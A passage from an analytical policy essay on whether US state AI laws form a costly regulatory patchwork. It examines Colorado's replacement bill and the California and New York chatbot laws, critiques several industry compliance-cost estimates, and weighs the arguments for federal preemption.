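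The replacement, SB 26-189, relies on disclosure and human review. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) describes the bill as introduced. From January 2027, developers would have to give deployers information about a system's training data, limitations and known harmful uses. Deployers would have to tell people before using software that materially influences a decision about them in areas such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance. After an adverse decision, deployers would have 30 days to explain the software's role and the person's right to a meaningful human review.

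To avoid duplicating other rules, the bill would also let lenders and schools that already have to give notices under federal law comply by giving those notices. Until 2030, the attorney general would normally have to allow a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Enforcement may start later than January because in April 2026 a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the 2024 law, or any amendment of it, before writing the rules and receiving a ruling in xAI's lawsuit.

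No other state has followed Colorado's original approach. MultiState identified about a dozen bills in 2025 that would have placed broad duties on deployers, and none became law. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. Brennen found a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. According to Engine, New York's Senate passed a Colorado-style bill that year, with independent audits for high-risk systems, and sent it to the Assembly in June. The bill has not become law.

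Companies that automate decisions still face various narrower rules. Hayden lists laws in Connecticut and Minnesota that let consumers opt out of profiling for significant automated decisions. Hayden also lists an Illinois law that bars employers from using predictive software to discriminate, including through stand-ins for race such as zip codes. A company could satisfy several of these laws at once by offering notices, opt-outs and human review in every state, but that is more than most states require.

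### Did a true patchwork arrive in 2026?

Ball, who had considered most of the 2025 bills harmless, wrote in January 2026 that a true patchwork was "not only possible, but perhaps even likely". He wrote that there were several frameworks for algorithmic pricing and several for AI transparency.

R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*, published in March, similarly argued that several patchworks already existed, most famously in rules on chatbots and algorithmic pricing. In August the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that inconsistent definitions and requirements in chatbot bills could make compliance harder, according to StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape".

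R Street's article conflates two complaints about state AI laws, that they conflict and that bad ideas spread from state to state. It warns of "contradictory" mandates but doesn't name two that a company could not obey together. Its main theme is the spread of bad ideas, which it calls "policy contagion". One example is Florida's proposed AI bill of rights, which inspired a similar proposal in Louisiana. Even if both proposals were bad policy, matching laws in the two states would not have been a patchwork.

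Ball based his forecast on proposed bills, so it has the same weakness as the count of 1,000 bills. One of his examples was a Tennessee bill that would have made it a serious felony to train an AI to act as a companion. Another was a Missouri bill that would have stopped minors from using language models for recreation. In September, twelve states had companion chatbot laws. Tennessee and Missouri were not among them, nor was Florida, where the hourly reminders had been proposed. Washington was one of the twelve, and its law began as the bill Ball had recommended as a better starting point.

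Steptoe's tracker covers five of the most active states: California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia. In early August it listed only four measures from the session as enacted. Three were the RAISE Act, its amendment and the Illinois law on frontier models. The fourth, in Virginia, directs a legislative commission to work on independent verification of AI instead of regulating high-risk systems directly. But California's legislature was still considering many bills, and the tracker leaves out many kinds of AI law.

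Ball was more accurate in other areas. Brennen counted 14 new laws on companion chatbots or similar products by July, eight of them from states under full Republican control. Most built on the 2025 laws in California and New York, but Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight. States also passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, and some states, including Connecticut and Nebraska, limited or regulated algorithmic pricing.

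The best evidence for Ball's argument came in the autumn, when the laws of the two states that had supplied the model for chatbot legislation diverged. In September California enacted a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). California's new rules also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

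New York took a different approach in October 2026 by banning a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for users under 18, including claiming to have emotions, using flattery and encouraging secrecy. Companies must also check users' ages by several methods, including at least one that does not rely on government identification, and then delete the age data, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

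A company can comply with both states' laws, but each requires mostly separate work. California requires an audit and a risk assessment, while New York bans certain features. Neither law is stricter overall, so a company cannot satisfy both by following one of them nationwide.

This is still not the true patchwork that Ball described. Tobey and colleagues grouped the duties in the twelve earlier laws under four headings, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the new California and New York laws could become models for other states in 2027. Two competing models would be closer to Ball's handful of frameworks. The wording of New York's ban may be a bigger problem for companies than differences among state laws. Gluck also said that several of the ban's categories are broad or undefined, so a company could have trouble telling where ordinary friendliness in a chatbot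 becomes a banned feature, even if New York were the only state with such a law.

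## What differing state laws cost, and whether the cost justifies preemption

Obeying several differing laws costs more than obeying one, and only the extra cost comes from the patchwork. Suppose a company spends $100,000 to make its hiring software comply with one state's law and another $30,000 to adapt it to a second state's. Replacing both laws with a federal law as strict as the first would save $30,000. A moratorium with no federal rules would save $130,000, but $100,000 of that would come from deregulation. Most of the figures that advocates of preemption cite are estimates of the cost of complying with a single law.

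### Simulated job losses

The most quoted estimate is that Colorado would have had 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less economic output by 2030 under SB 24-205, the discrimination law the state has since replaced. It comes from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a report for the Common Sense Institute, which calls itself "a leading voice for free enterprise". The institute assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in finance, real estate, health care, education, insurance and legal services, then used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, to estimate the effects. It said it chose 1% partly because data were scarce and partly to show that even a small burden could do serious harm. The institute did not measure the cost of compliance, so its estimate is no evidence that the law would have raised costs by 1%.

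The report's estimate for personnel departments starts from an actual budget. If employers spent up to 10% more on HR technology, the direct cost would be at most $99.4 million and Colorado would have 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030. This estimate excludes lending, insurance and medical decisions, so the full effect would be larger, but 1,480 jobs is far fewer than 40,000.

The estimates for AI developers vary even more. The institute estimated 328 or 764 lost jobs, depending on the measure of investment, based on the fall in European venture investment after the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. It reached 30,359 only by assuming a 40% cut in the technology sector's contribution to growth. The GDPR is also a questionable basis for estimating the cost of a patchwork, since one of its main purposes was to replace differing national rules with a common one.

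Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, extended the Colorado estimate to the whole country. They say that applying Colorado's requirements nationwide could slow small businesses' AI investment by 0.17% and reduce employment by 92,000 jobs, but they do not explain the 0.17% figure. Their higher estimates, losses of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030, depend on a 1% decline in productivity that they say the Common Sense Institute "projects".

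The institute had borrowed that 1% from the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, and described it as an assumption about missed growth, not an actual decline. *The $38 Billion Mistake* (Longe, 2025) says "we assumed that businesses would become 1% less efficient". Longe's assumption about Florida became a scenario for Colorado and then a projection for the United States.

The results are also hard to reconcile. Longe's model, which included an additional loss of productivity among individual workers, projected a 1.9% reduction in Florida's GDP in 2030, while the Chamber's $53.7 billion is only about 0.15% of forecast national GDP for that year. The Chamber also simulated one law in force everywhere. A federal statute that copied Colorado's would have had the same simulated cost, so neither of the Chamber's figures measures the cost of differing laws.

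The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preemption would be worth $600 billion over ten years to the federal budget alone, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue. Its 2025 paper, *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws*, takes a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and attributes the entire gain to preemption. That would be correct only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws stayed in force.

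### The PerceptIn case

According to a January 2026 commentary in Fortune, the self-driving vehicle startup PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI rules, faced a bill of more than $344,000 per project, and has since gone out of business.

The numbers come from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023). Wu was PerceptIn's chief operating officer and Liu its chief executive, though the commentary credits their analysis to "Harvard Kennedy School researchers". In their account, the $10,000 was the budget for a pilot project in a European city. City officials asked for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios, and the work took 400 person-days instead of 20 and cost $200,000. The $344,000 is an average per project. Their other two cases are from China, where PerceptIn spent $300,000 a year on a test site, and Japan, where it spent $500,000 on promotion and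 preparation to win officials' confidence. They describe no American case, and they wrote before Colorado passed the first broad state AI law.

Wu and Liu also complained that the relevant rules did not yet exist in China, so PerceptIn had to invent its own tests and then persuade the regulator to accept them. They want a global standard and an agency like the Food and Drug Administration. Their argument supports clear national rules, but not a moratorium that sets no rules.

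The commentary also repeats their calculation that a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs turns a startup's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. The firms in it are hypothetical. After production costs, other expenses and the compliance costs that grow with sales, each firm keeps 23% of its revenue. Fixed compliance costs come out of that:

operating margin = 23% − (fixed compliance cost ÷ revenue)

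The first and last rows below come from Wu and Liu. The middle row applies the same formula to a case where two more laws each add a fifth of the first law's cost.

| Fixed compliance cost | Startup with $2 million in revenue | "Tech giant" with $20 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (one law) | 13% | 22% |
| $280,000 (three laws that mostly overlap) | 9% | 21.6% |
| $600,000 (three laws with no overlap) | −7% | 20% |

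The startup loses money only if the laws have little in common. Wu and Liu give no data on how much the laws overlap, but the state AI laws that companies actually face overlap a good deal. Under the formula, fixed costs do hurt small firms more, since every extra $100,000 takes five percentage points off the startup's margin and half a point off the larger firm's.

### The official estimates

The Fortune commentary says compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems and attributes this to "industry estimates". The figure comes from a study for the European Commission on the EU's proposed AI Act, which put compliance at €29,277 for a product that cost €170,000 to develop. The Brussels think tank CEPS, which led the study, objected when another group applied the 17% to all AI spending. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the figure applies only to high-risk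 systems, which the study assumed were 10% of all AI systems, and only to companies that do not already meet any of the requirements. If high-risk systems account for a tenth of AI spending, the average overhead across all AI spending is at most 1.7%.

CEPS acknowledged the burden on small firms, noting that a company with no quality management system could spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up. But the AI Act is a single law for the whole EU, so these are again the costs of one set of rules. The App Association (2025), which lobbies for small app developers, is more careful with the 17% figure, saying it applies to systems "subject to regulation". It favours preemption but concedes that the full cost of a multi-state approach "remains unclear".

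The Chamber and the Fortune commentary put the cost of California's rules to a small business at nearly $16,000 a year. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, from August 2025, gives $16,377 for a package of rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. Much of that cost has little to do with AI. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) breaks down an earlier draft of the estimate. Cybersecurity audits accounted for $2.0 billion of the first-year total of about $3.4 billion, automated decisions for $835 million and risk assessments for $207 million.

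Few small businesses would have to pay this cost. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2023), the state's privacy law covers companies that have more than $25 million in revenue, sell or share personal information on a large scale, or get most of their revenue from it. The 2025 filing estimates that the new rules affect between 6,915 and 27,659 small businesses in California. Crenshaw and Richards nevertheless apply the cost to 29.2 million small businesses in other states, and imagine a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI to expand across state lines. A coffee shop of ordinary size that does not trade in customers' data would have no costs under these rules.

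The official figures may still be too low for the firms that do have to comply. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) cites an outside report's claim that the agency understated the costs of its draft and overstated the savings. Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, points out that the agency's economists used in-house wages, although many small firms would have to hire consultants. A first risk assessment would cost $17,760 at the consultant rate of $148 an hour, compared with $6,768 at the in-house rate of $56.40.

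Rinehart's other evidence is weaker. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the hours needed. For a risk assessment, two gave far more than the official figure, and the third gave a range that included it. Rinehart also estimates that the automated-decision rules will cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years, but the official inputs Rinehart quotes, $835 million in the first year and up to $250 million in each later year, add up to at most about $3.1 billion over the same period.

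### What small businesses say

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025) reports a survey that asked about differing laws. TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption* says the survey covered 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees in June 2025. According to CIO Dive, 65% were worried about compliance and litigation costs from being subject to different state laws on "privacy, AI and technology", up 14 points from 2024.

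Crenshaw and Richards present this as concern about "conflicting AI laws", though some respondents may have been thinking of privacy laws. They add that a third of owners would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's, and another fifth would be less likely to use it at all. Those answers are about strict rules, and owners might well respond the same way to a strict federal law.

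The survey found that the worry is widespread but did not measure what differing laws cost. Meanwhile, the share of small businesses using generative AI rose from 40% to 58% in a year. Of the firms that use AI, 63% rely mostly or entirely on tools built by other companies. Those suppliers would handle developers' duties, although the firms could still owe their own customers notices or explanations.

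### Has anyone measured the cost of divergence?

The closest attempt concerns privacy. ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* estimates that 50 state privacy laws would impose $98 billion to $112 billion a year in out-of-state costs, meaning costs that one state's law places on businesses in other states. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) reached this figure in four steps:

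1. It counted the privacy restrictions in force in each state in each year from 2003 to 2021.
2. To each state's count it added the other states' restrictions, weighted by each of those states' share of the national market in data-related industries.
3. It multiplied the total by a measure of how much each industry relies on data, and compared the resulting score with the industry's profits. One more point on the score went with a 0.39% fall in profits.
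4. It applied that percentage to an imagined future in which every state has a privacy law, with ten, four or two restrictions.

The second step treats identical laws as a patchwork. Suppose every state passed the same law with four restrictions. A state with 2% of the market would get 4 points for its own law and another 3.92 for the other states' laws, which nearly doubles its estimated cost. But a company could do most of the compliance work once and use it in all fifty states. ITIF also says its model cannot separate the components of the loss, so we can't tell how much comes from duplicated compliance work.

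ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) presented $1 trillion as the extra cost of state laws over ten years compared with a single federal law, but its model doesn't include a federal law. In separate work, ITIF (2022) estimated that a federal law like the GDPR would cost $122 billion a year and a narrower one $6 billion. The difference, $116 billion a year, is more than ITIF's highest estimate of the patchwork's out-of-state cost. By ITIF's estimates, the content of a federal law affects cost about as much as having one law instead of many.

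State privacy laws are also more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. Crenshaw (2026) counts 20 states with comprehensive laws, most of them based on Virginia's, and names California and Maryland as stricter outliers.

There seems to be no estimate of the cost of divergence between state AI laws. California's official form has a line for extra costs due to differences between state and federal rules, where the agency entered "none", but it has no line for differences between states. Companies could supply the data by recording the hours they spend complying with the first state's law and with each one after it. They rarely publish such data, and Wu and Liu note that accounting standards let them include compliance costs in research or administrative spending when the amount is not material.

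### From cost to preemption

Nobody has measured what differing state laws cost, but the cost could still be large. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) argues that national rules make sense when companies lose more from varied rules than people gain from rules that suit their own state. The case for national rules is strongest for the development of large AI models, which are expensive to build and much the same wherever people use them. It is weaker for mortgage software or self-driving cars, because states have long experience in regulating those areas. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins called the threat of conflicting laws on model development "plausible, but unrealized". New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, but these largely follow California's.

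Even a national industry may be able to tolerate some variation in state laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that carmakers in the 1960s came to accept two emissions standards, one for California and one for the rest of the country, but not more than two.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that fixed costs fall hardest on small firms, and the margin calculation confirms this. But legislators can exempt small firms, as California's privacy thresholds mostly do. Wu and Liu also suggest that specialist companies could handle compliance for many startups at once.

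The center also argues that a national company must follow the most restrictive state's rules everywhere. This is close to Thierer's complaint about states that try to set national standards, and Congress has acted on this kind of complaint before. Weeks after Vermont's labelling rule for genetically modified food took effect, a federal law replaced it with a weaker national standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that experts widely thought the Vermont rule misguided and that about half the states were considering something similar. Experts may have widely thought Colorado's AI law misguided too, but far fewer than half the states considered something similar.

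The main objection to the 2025 moratorium was that it would have removed state rules and put nothing in their place. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that Congress usually supplies a federal rule when it preempts state law, and that the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar states from legislating in a field without a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that there would be no gap, because negligence, product liability, consumer protection and civil rights law already apply to AI. This is a good answer for a biased hiring tool, because a rejected applicant can sue, but a poor one for frontier models, because those laws mostly provide remedies after harm has happened and do not make developers publish safety plans or report incidents. The center says that truly catastrophic risks are a matter for Congress, but the moratorium did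 not deal with them.

Weinberg argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that the variety is itself valuable, because many legislatures will find solutions that a single one would miss. Weinberg wants Congress to set only minimum standards for the largest risks, and sees "no systematic evidence that state AI laws have materially slowed innovation". That is true, but most of the laws are too new to have produced much evidence either way. State experiments are also useful only if somebody checks the results. Colorado's original law never took effect, so other states could learn from it about the politics of AI regulation but not about whether impact assessments reduce discrimination.

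Most of the cost estimates also leave out benefits. The Common Sense Institute says it generally did not address effects on consumers, so its model gives no value to a fair decision on a loan. California's agency estimated benefits of $282 billion over ten years, against costs of $4.8 billion. That ratio is doubtful too. The benefit the agency quantified is a reduction in cybercrime, which it expects to grow from $1 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037, and this is little evidence of the value of rules on automated decisions. The Cato Institute (2025) replies that compliance estimates also leave out costs, above all the "projects, products, and innovations that never materialize". The estimates do omit both benefits and costs, and nobody has shown which omission is larger.

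*The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues that if state laws were an existential threat, the industry would accept substantial federal rules in exchange for preemption. Instead, it began by backing the 2025 moratorium, and prominent advocates of a national standard attacked California's fairly light SB 53. The essay also notes that investors put $211 billion into American AI startups in 2025, up 85% in a year. This evidence is weaker than the lobbying, because investment in the best-funded AI companies reveals little about how state laws affect a small firm that sells hiring software, and investment might have been higher without those laws. The essay acknowledges that the industry is not united and that compliance costs could yet rise enough to change its position.

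The history of privacy legislation is better evidence. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a federal privacy bill that would have preempted state laws. Advertisers opposed its limits on data collection, and technology companies opposed letting individuals sue and exempting some state laws from preemption. ITIF had just estimated that 50 state privacy laws would cost $209 billion to $239 billion a year in total, compared with $122 billion for a strict federal law. Companies that believed those estimates should have preferred even a strict federal law to the patchwork. They may have been holding out for a lighter bill, which would have been reasonable when only a few states had privacy laws. Congress has still not passed a bill of either kind.
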